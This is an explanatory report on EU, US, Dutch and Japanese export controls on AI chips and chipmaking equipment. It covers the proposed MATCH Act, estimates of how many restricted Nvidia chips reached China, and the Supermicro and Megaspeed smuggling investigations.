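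An A100 server might still have needed an EU license under an older entry, 4A003, which covers computers with more than 70 "weighted teraflops". This measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions. One A100 performs up to 19.5 trillion of these operations a second, and the formula reduces this by a tenth, to about 17.6 weighted teraflops. A server with eight A100s would reach about 140 if the chips count as sharing memory. But weighted teraflops are a poor measure of AI hardware, because AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer.

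The EU's chip entry probably has less effect than the US one, even where the thresholds match, because Europe has no large maker of AI chips and Nvidia's chips can go from Taiwan to Asian customers without passing through the EU. The entry mainly stops companies from buying chips in Europe and sending them on. The EU has more influence through the chipmaking machines Europe produces than through chips.

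### Machines, software and know-how

The lithography entry shows how a small change in a formula can bring a whole class of machines under control. A machine's resolution, the smallest feature it can print, is

resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and K is a constant that reflects how the factory runs the process. Annex I already controlled machines with a resolution of 45 nanometers or less, with K set at 0.35. The best deep ultraviolet machines, which shine light through a film of water, have a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35. Their resolution under that formula is 50 nanometers, so they escaped. The new entry, 3B501.f, sets K at 0.25. The same machine now comes out at 36 nanometers, within the limit.

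To exclude older models from the controls, the Commission added a test of overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The new entry covers only machines with an overlay error of at most 1.5 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a much shorter wavelength, were already controlled under 3B001. The 2025 list at first covered them twice, and a correction in February 2026 removed the duplicate (published in Polish as European Commission, *Sprostowanie do rozporządzenia delegowanego Komisji (UE) 2025/2003*, 2026).

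Other parts of 3B501 cover etching and deposition. One etching entry covers tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers need this for gate-all-around transistors. They stack alternating layers of the two materials, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave thin silicon channels. The deposition entries cover specific methods of depositing metals such as tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium. The list also includes masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the membranes that protect them, and electron microscopes that can help reconstruct a chip's design.

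The software controls cover programs for operating many of these machines, programs for preparing extreme ultraviolet masks, and the gate-all-around design software in 3D006. They exempt software in the public domain and most programs that anyone can buy and install without much help. Among the technology controls, 3E505 covers "process recipes", the settings for each step in making gate-all-around chips, but not maintenance know-how. 4E001 covers know-how for developing, producing or using listed AI computers, except the minimum a customer needs to run a computer approved for export.

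### The update of November 2026

The Commission published its next list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the following day. When the Commission announced the list in September, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that it combines changes that three international regimes agreed in 2025 with additional commitments that the member states accepted within Wassenaar.

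Most of the chip-related additions are production equipment. *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the trade software company AEB, lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and for cleaning single wafers. The update also added integrated circuits to 3A501, including some with digital processing units. A chip with a TPP below 6,000 that needed no license under the 2025 list may therefore need one now.

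### What the EU leaves out

EU law treats sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, but not renting out chips, so the main legal limit on such rentals in Europe is US law. A data center in Frankfurt could rent 1,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai without an EU license, but it would need a US one because that many chips exceed the limit in BIS's November rule.

Annex I has no entry for model weights either. Its electronics and computer categories cover software and technology for making chips and computers, not the models that run on them. AEB mentions neither weights nor remote access among the 2026 changes. In principle, unpublished weights could fall under another entry if they contained know-how that the EU controls, such as how to make a gate-all-around transistor.

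The EU also has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with Dutch machines is outside EU control unless someone brings it into the EU. When an unlisted product leaves the EU with a listed part inside, authorities consider whether the part is the product's principal element and whether a buyer could feasibly remove it, taking into account the quantity, value and know-how involved. They do not apply a fixed percentage like the American 25%.

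### How much should Brussels decide?

Supporters of more central control argue that national lists leave gaps and that governments acting alone are exposed to pressure. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports after pressure from the United States, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes the common list as a way to keep countries from facing such pressure alone. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the change "vital for the economic security of European companies". A single list also saves work for companies with factories in several countries.

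The first objection is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Licensing decisions often depend on intelligence about the buyer, which governments are reluctant to share even with each other. The 500 series freed the EU from Russia's veto, but it requires all 27 governments to agree, so any member state close to Beijing or worried about its own exporters could hold up an entry. A common policy can also expose the whole EU to retaliation over one country's machines. Some observers cited by Holland High Tech urge caution because China restricts exports of critical minerals. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote trade in dual-use items with EU* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that it would keep easing rare earth licenses for the EU and hoped for help with "key licensing cases" in return. The Commission cannot approve those cases because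 member states make the licensing decisions.

The case for a common list is stronger than the case for central licensing. Whether a machine can make advanced chips is a technical question with the same answer in every member state, and if one state leaves the machine off its list, it can undermine the other states' controls. It is harder for officials in Brussels to judge whether a particular buyer is trustworthy. But as long as licensing stays national, a common list guarantees only that a national authority examines each sale, and different authorities may still reach different decisions.

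The European Commission (2026) is evaluating the regulation to find out where it falls short. The evaluation opened on June 25, and a 12-week public consultation closed on October 15. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and to reduce the burden on companies. These aims conflict when each new threat adds items to the control list, though wider general authorizations for exports to allies could serve both. The Commission can keep adding items by delegated act during the review. It would almost certainly need a new law, approved by Parliament and the Council, to control remote access or take over licensing.

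## How are chipmaking tools controlled, and why do Washington and Europe disagree?

The Dutch company ASML has never shipped its most advanced lithography machines to China, and since 2023 it has needed Dutch licenses to sell China the best machines of the older type. The United States controls a wider range of tools, along with parts, repairs and some work by its own citizens. As of December 9, 2026, Congress is considering a bill that would extend US limits to Dutch and Japanese machines if those governments do not adopt similar limits.

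### What each kind of lithography can print

A smuggled AI chip adds one chip to China's supply, but a lithography machine can help make chips for decades. The machines are also much harder to smuggle, because an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine weighs more than 150 tons and ASML's engineers have to install and maintain it.

EUV machines print using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines because their light passes through water, can print features 36 nanometers wide (see the previous section). By the same formula, an EUV machine with the usual aperture of 0.33 can print features about 10 nanometers wide. Each line needs a gap of the same width beside it, so lines can repeat every 72 nanometers with immersion DUV and about every 20 with EUV.

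"7-nanometer" is a marketing label, and the closest wires in chips sold under it are about 40 nanometers apart. An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure. A factory using DUV has to print half of the lines and then fit the other half between them, and the finest features need even more steps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with DUV in 2018, so a country without EUV can still make advanced chips.

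But each extra pass takes machine time and can ruin chips, especially if the new lines are slightly out of place. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass ruins 2% of the chips. With one pass per layer, 82% survive (0.98¹⁰), but with four, only 45% do (0.98⁴⁰). Withholding EUV therefore raises the cost of advanced chips and lowers output. To stop production, governments would also have to restrict DUV machines, which factories use for ordinary chips too.

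### The US rules on tools and memory

In October 2022 BIS required licenses to sell certain listed tools to anyone in China. Under the same rules, a seller needs a license to supply a Chinese plant with any item subject to US jurisdiction, even an ordinary pump, if it knows the plant will use the item to make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means chips with three-dimensional transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometers or finer. BIS set separate limits for memory. It presumed it would deny license applications for Chinese-owned plants and reviewed those for foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, case by case.

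The same rule required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a license before helping an advanced Chinese plant, even if none of the equipment was subject to US jurisdiction. Within days, US toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or close allies, provided the company has no Chinese majority owner. The rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies.

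BIS expanded the tool controls in December 2024 and added new foreign direct product rules, as described in Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). These rules can cover a foreign-made machine because it contains a chip made with US technology, as nearly every modern machine does. But BIS exempted listed tools exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, leaving their governments to control those sales.

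The same rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. BIS divides a stack's bandwidth by its area and requires a license for China if the result exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An HBM3 stack has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second and an area of about 110 square millimeters, so its result is about 7.4. All HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China until BIS restricted that chip separately.

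BIS also widened its definition of advanced memory to make it harder for China to produce its own HBM. Thousands of vertical connections join the memory dies in an HBM stack. A plant that makes memory dies with more than 3,000 of these connections now counts as advanced, so suppliers need licenses to equip it.

### The foundry presumption

A Chinese company that cannot get good tools may instead design an AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, which could not legally order one from TSMC. TSMC had reportedly made it for another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei.

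BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 it put the burden of proof on them by presuming, as described in the first section, that an advanced logic chip is a data center AI chip under 3A090.a. The presumption matters because many less powerful chips fall outside that entry if they are not designed or marketed for data centers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains.

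The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption. The simplest applies if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the designer, or if the designer counts as "authorized", a temporary status for companies from Taiwan and allied countries. Authorized designers face extra checks and quarterly reporting. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for approval applications to December 31. Companies that apply in time may then count as authorized for 180 days.

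In the other two ways, either the foundry packages the chip outside China or a packaging company approved by BIS does so, and whoever packages it confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager can estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die reaches the limit at 300 square millimeters. A typical phone processor covers about 100 square millimeters, while a large AI chip covers about 800. Splitting the AI chip into smaller dies doesn't avoid the limit, because it applies to the whole package.

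Designers that are neither approved nor authorized could use only the two packaging options, and in November 2026 BIS narrowed their options. According to Morrison Foerster, which options a designer loses depends on where it or its ultimate parent is based. The change makes it harder for a small Chinese company with a real phone chip to prove that the chip is harmless.

### Dutch and Japanese licensing

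In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC, China's largest foundry. The first Trump administration objected, and the Dutch government let the license expire in 2019. ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

The Dutch government extended its controls to DUV after talks with the United States and Japan in early 2023. From September 1, 2023, ASML needed a license to export its NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines outside the EU. Existing licenses let ASML ship some of them to China until the end of the year, but the government partly revoked one before it expired.

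Two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch controls. They align patterns less accurately but can still help make advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS used a zero de minimis limit to claim jurisdiction over such machines if they were going to advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models on its own control list, which ended the US claim and returned licensing decisions to the Netherlands. It added some measuring and inspection equipment to the list in April 2025.

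The EU's 2025 list covers only the more accurate immersion machines, so control of the two older models still depended on the Dutch national list.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The main companies affected are Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen. Like the Dutch rules, the Japanese ones do not name China, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for shipments to about 40 friendly countries.

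### What the allied controls leave open

The biggest difference is that Dutch and Japanese controls mostly depend on which machine is being sold, while many US controls also depend on which factory will use it. An American company needs a license to sell even an unlisted etching tool to an advanced SMIC plant. A Japanese competitor may not need one unless its tool is subject to US jurisdiction.

Unlisted machines can be very useful to a plant that makes advanced chips. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and only some need the most accurate lithography, so the plant can save its best machines for those and print the rest on older ones. A buyer can also order a machine for a plant that makes ordinary chips and later use it to make advanced ones, which the seller may find hard to detect.

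Parts and servicing are another gap. Chinese toolmakers need foreign lasers, lenses, pumps and control systems for their own machines, and chip plants need spare parts and software updates for the foreign machines they already have. ASML's non-American engineers can do much of this work in China without a US license. A ban on servicing could gradually put the existing machines out of use, which a ban on new sales would not do.

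ASML's revenue from China rose after the controls began, from €2.9 billion in 2022 (14% of the company's total) to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024 (36%). Stanciuc puts China's share in 2025 at nearly a third. Reiners puts it at about a fifth, but that figure may refer to 2026, for which ASML had forecast a decline.

These figures show that the controls left a very large trade in place and that Chinese factories could stockpile machines while governments negotiated. They do not measure violations, because they include machines for ordinary chips and for foreign-owned plants in China. In 2023 and 2024, ASML was also filling old orders, and Chinese companies were buying ahead of tighter rules.

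### How the MATCH Act would work

Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the US House of Representatives on April 2. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, and it has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Baumgartner offered a softer text for the committee session, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

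| | Bill of April 2 | Substitute for April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on restricted sales | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Denial | License required |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

Both versions begin with a review in which US officials would list the plants that warrant restrictions and the "chokepoint" tools and parts, which China and other countries of concern cannot make in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The United States would then ask the countries that produce such tools to control their export to all of China and to restrict other supplies going to the listed plants.

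If an ally had not done so by the deadline, BIS would have to apply US controls to its exports. The bill would let BIS claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine if it contained any controlled US content or a chip presumed to be made with US technology. BIS could also restrict the use of American parts in the machine. ASML would be vulnerable to this because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. The substitute lists DUV light sources as a possible chokepoint.

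The first version would have covered all immersion DUV machines, regardless of their accuracy. The substitute drops that wording but appears to include most of the same machines through a reference to the US control list. It would also restrict supplies to every Chinese toolmaker. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned chip plants in China. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

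Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the final defense bill was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that putting tool controls into law would make them almost impossible for a later administration to change. That seems too strong, because the bill has a five-year limit, at least in its April versions. Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively it applies the law.

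### The case for making allies match

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that China can get around US controls by buying from US allies. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, calls this the "allied gap". A second argument, from Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, is that adversaries should not be able to buy chokepoint tools that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

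The other argument is commercial. If Lam Research cannot sell an etching tool to a Chinese plant but Tokyo Electron can, the United States loses the sale and China still gets the tool. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes this competitive disadvantage as one of the bill's main concerns and names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's primary targets.

The commercial argument is weak for those three companies. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so a Chinese order for an immersion scanner takes no business from a US rival. The argument is much stronger for etching, deposition and inspection tools, where American companies compete with Tokyo Electron and others.

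Even in those markets, sales figures give it only partial support. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue rose from about a quarter to 44% in the year to March 2024. But China's share of Lam's revenue also rose, from 26% to 42% in the year to June 2024, and its share of Applied Materials' revenue rose by a smaller amount. Chinese factories were buying from US and allied companies alike, mostly tools that needed no license. US companies probably lost sales at the restricted plants, but how many of those orders went to allied competitors cannot be determined from company totals.

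### Europe's objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules, and its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. The ministry also cited economic risks, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

In October, the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at stake, as reported in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If China accounts for a fifth to a third of ASML's 2025 revenue of about €33 billion, ASML's sales there are worth €6.6 billion to €11 billion. The $9 billion estimate therefore seems close to a worst case, in which ASML would lose most of its business in China.

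Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. Several ministers raised the issue with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately.

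Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that the EU shared the American security aim but warned against coercing European toolmakers.

European law would also make it hard for the Dutch government to comply in full. The Netherlands can add machines to its national list on grounds of public security. But the MATCH Act calls for licenses for all items bound for certain plants, and the EU's rule on unlisted goods for military use probably does not apply to China (see the previous section). The bill would allow other controls with "the same practical effect", so the Dutch government might meet much of the demand by adding more machines to its list.

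ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objected in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. This is plausible, since a plant that cannot buy from ASML has to try Chinese machines. But the bill by definition targets tools that China cannot yet make well in large numbers, so the restrictions could still hold back its factories for years. Chinese toolmakers already have state support and strong reasons to replace foreign suppliers, too.

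Reiners thinks that China might retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines, and that pressure from Washington could strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged at short notice to travel to the United States on December 9 to argue against the bill, according to APA's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026).

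### Do tools leak through Europe?

Šefčovič defended the EU's export controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). If leakage means shipping controlled machines without a license, the claim is largely credible for lithography, because the machines are enormous, few companies sell them, and ASML knows where it installs them. No EUV machine is known to have reached China from Europe.

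"No leakage" is too absolute, because know-how has leaked. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing confidential chip technology to Russia. ASML has also disclosed that a former employee in China stole technical data. Neither case involved a controlled machine.

Illegal tool sales are a problem in the United States as well as in allied countries. In February 2026, the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had sent equipment to SMIC through South Korea without the required licenses.

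By leakage, supporters of the MATCH Act mostly mean legal sales that help China make advanced chips, and they have stronger evidence for this kind of leakage. SMIC used immersion DUV machines to make the 7-nanometer processor in a phone that Huawei launched in August 2023, just before the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the best DUV machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of tools in 2024 from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, 66% more than in 2022. It found that differences between national rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

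But much of the $38 billion went to American companies, and the figure includes tools for ordinary chips. The Dutch government has also closed part of the gap since 2023 by requiring licenses for more immersion machines. The case for the MATCH Act is therefore weaker for new sales of those machines than for unlisted tools, parts and servicing, where the rules still differ most. Servicing matters most for the machines already in China, which restrictions on new sales don't affect.

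## How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. This is the central figure in the most detailed public estimate, and the true number could be less than half or more than double that. Neither government publishes a count. The estimates below cover chips physically in China, not those Chinese companies rent abroad.

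Researchers add up different chip models by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.3 H100s. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory speed.

### Estimates built from known cases

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The study modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, a working cloud company in a third country orders chips in bulk and ships some of them to China. The researchers took plausible order sizes and numbers of companies from press reports, then ran the model many times with random values.

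As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock suggested a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can exaggerate, and two can advertise the same chips. CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

The 660,000 figure comes from *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It combines two estimates of the same quantity.

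Epoch AI based one estimate on reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total is four times the detected number at a 25% detection rate and would be ten times at 10%, so this guess affects the result more than any single case does. This method gave a median of 530,000.

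The other estimate starts from China's gray market. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles (about 200 to 12,000 a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. The median result is 700,000. Journalists can see the sellers because sellers need to find customers, but a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to advertise.

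The reported cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented total of 282,000. Nvidia now says it has located nearly all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is right, the total falls to about 171,000.

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the total at 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI's market estimate uses much of the CNAS method.

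### Estimates from trade and supply-chain records

Customs data offer a more independent check. Smugglers have good reason to mislead customs officers in the country a server leaves, but much less reason to mislead Chinese officers, because selling these chips is legal in China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 to $400,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for 64,000 to 85,000 chips.

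Ordinary servers need no license and may account for part of the gap. Trade figures for two countries also rarely match exactly. But the comparison covers only one route and misses anything mislabeled at both ends.

The highest recent figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Outsiders cannot easily check the number because it comes from a model of chip production and shipments that the firm sells to subscribers. The model compares servers shipped from factories with servers found in data centers outside China, so an error in either total, such as a data center the firm missed, would look like smuggling.

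Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. But an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and a B200 server about 14. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or about 860,000 B200s, which equal 1.9 million H100s in computing power. These numbers are lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

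In December the firm published some of its supporting evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records with China. The ratio is weaker evidence of illegal trade than it seems, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia on its way to China therefore widens the gap whether or not anyone broke the law.

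Prices are better evidence. The servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. The firm estimated that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion that year. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, that is about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips.

Procurement records prove individual cases but are little help in estimating the total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because the count includes only chips named in the documents.

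| Estimate | Period and scope | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25, Malaysian route only | About 85,000 if H100s, 145,000 if B200s |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | About 1.2 million if H100s, 1.9 million if B200s |

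The SemiAnalysis figure covers almost a year more than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers moved 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, and another year at that rate or somewhat faster would bring its total to more than 1.1 million. So the two estimates are compatible, but the higher one could still be wrong.

### How that compares with China's legal supply

According to Epoch AI's comparison, China had legally imported or produced chips equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, including H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s. If smuggled chips added another 660,000 H100 equivalents, they made up about 35% of the total. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

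Smuggling probably also exceeded legal imports of Nvidia chips in 2026. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licenses by early November. Even if half of the $11 billion trade did not involve smuggling, the other half would have paid for more than twice as many chips. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips provide almost half of the compute available to China.

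Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's AI compute than of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair for the world market, since 660,000 H100 equivalents were only about 3% of the global stock. But China has much less compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, including the chips it makes itself.

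### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, an employee there; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia was the stated buyer of the servers, and that most of them went on to China. The March indictment gives a firm value only for the servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that running all the servers it ordered would have taken more than 100 megawatts, a large part of the few hundred megawatts that all of Thailand's data centers can supply.

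On December 8 prosecutors replaced the charges with a broader set, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new defendant is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that Shao helped pay for servers and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with military ties. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege the group showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left.

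The new indictment connects the two best-known smuggling cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. It alleges that Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and send them to Megaspeed (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Epoch AI had treated the cases as separate, so its list may count some of these servers twice. At eight chips each, 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, a small part of either case's total.

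None of this has gone before a jury. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is awaiting trial. Sun also pleaded not guilty, but signed a plea agreement in September. The December indictment does not name Supermicro or Megaspeed as a defendant.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, placed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting was generally legal at the time. US investigators want to know whether some of the servers also went to China.

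Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Late that year, Nvidia checked the company's sites at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one".

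Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory. Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), the former executive whom prosecutors appear to describe as "Owner-1", has not been charged.

Singapore's police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that a year later the police found insufficient evidence of any offense by Alice Huang. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

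A missing chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be in an unlisted warehouse or on its way to a new site. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia first failed to find are therefore much weaker evidence of smuggling than the Supermicro indictment, in which prosecutors say they can trace deliveries. Nvidia could settle most of the question by giving investigators the serial numbers and locations from its second count.

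### Were the inquiries held back?

On November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of their investigation into Megaspeed, an unusual step while a case is still open. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead.

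Critics interpret the same events differently. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, after Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials on the case to ask about it, and the Justice Department later took over. Jensen Huang's personal relationship with her, which he admitted in November 2026, made that contact look worse.

The order of events does not show that anyone blocked the inquiry. BIS cannot prosecute crimes, so it normally hands over a case once it becomes criminal. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports, but did not say which ones. The complaint about speed is better supported. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for months after Commerce opened its inquiry, and the first charges that mention the company's dealings came 18 months after the inspection. In the Supermicro case, too, a long time passed between BIS's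 hold on shipments to the suspected buyer and the first indictment.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported deals. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and Congress approved $235 million. In 2025 the agency had fewer than 600 staff for all its work, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

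An end-use check is a visit to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. It works only if the host government allows it and the inspector can tell real equipment from fake. BIS needs the Chinese government's consent to carry out checks in China. A check can also fail in a friendly country if the inspector only looks at the machines, as the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case show.

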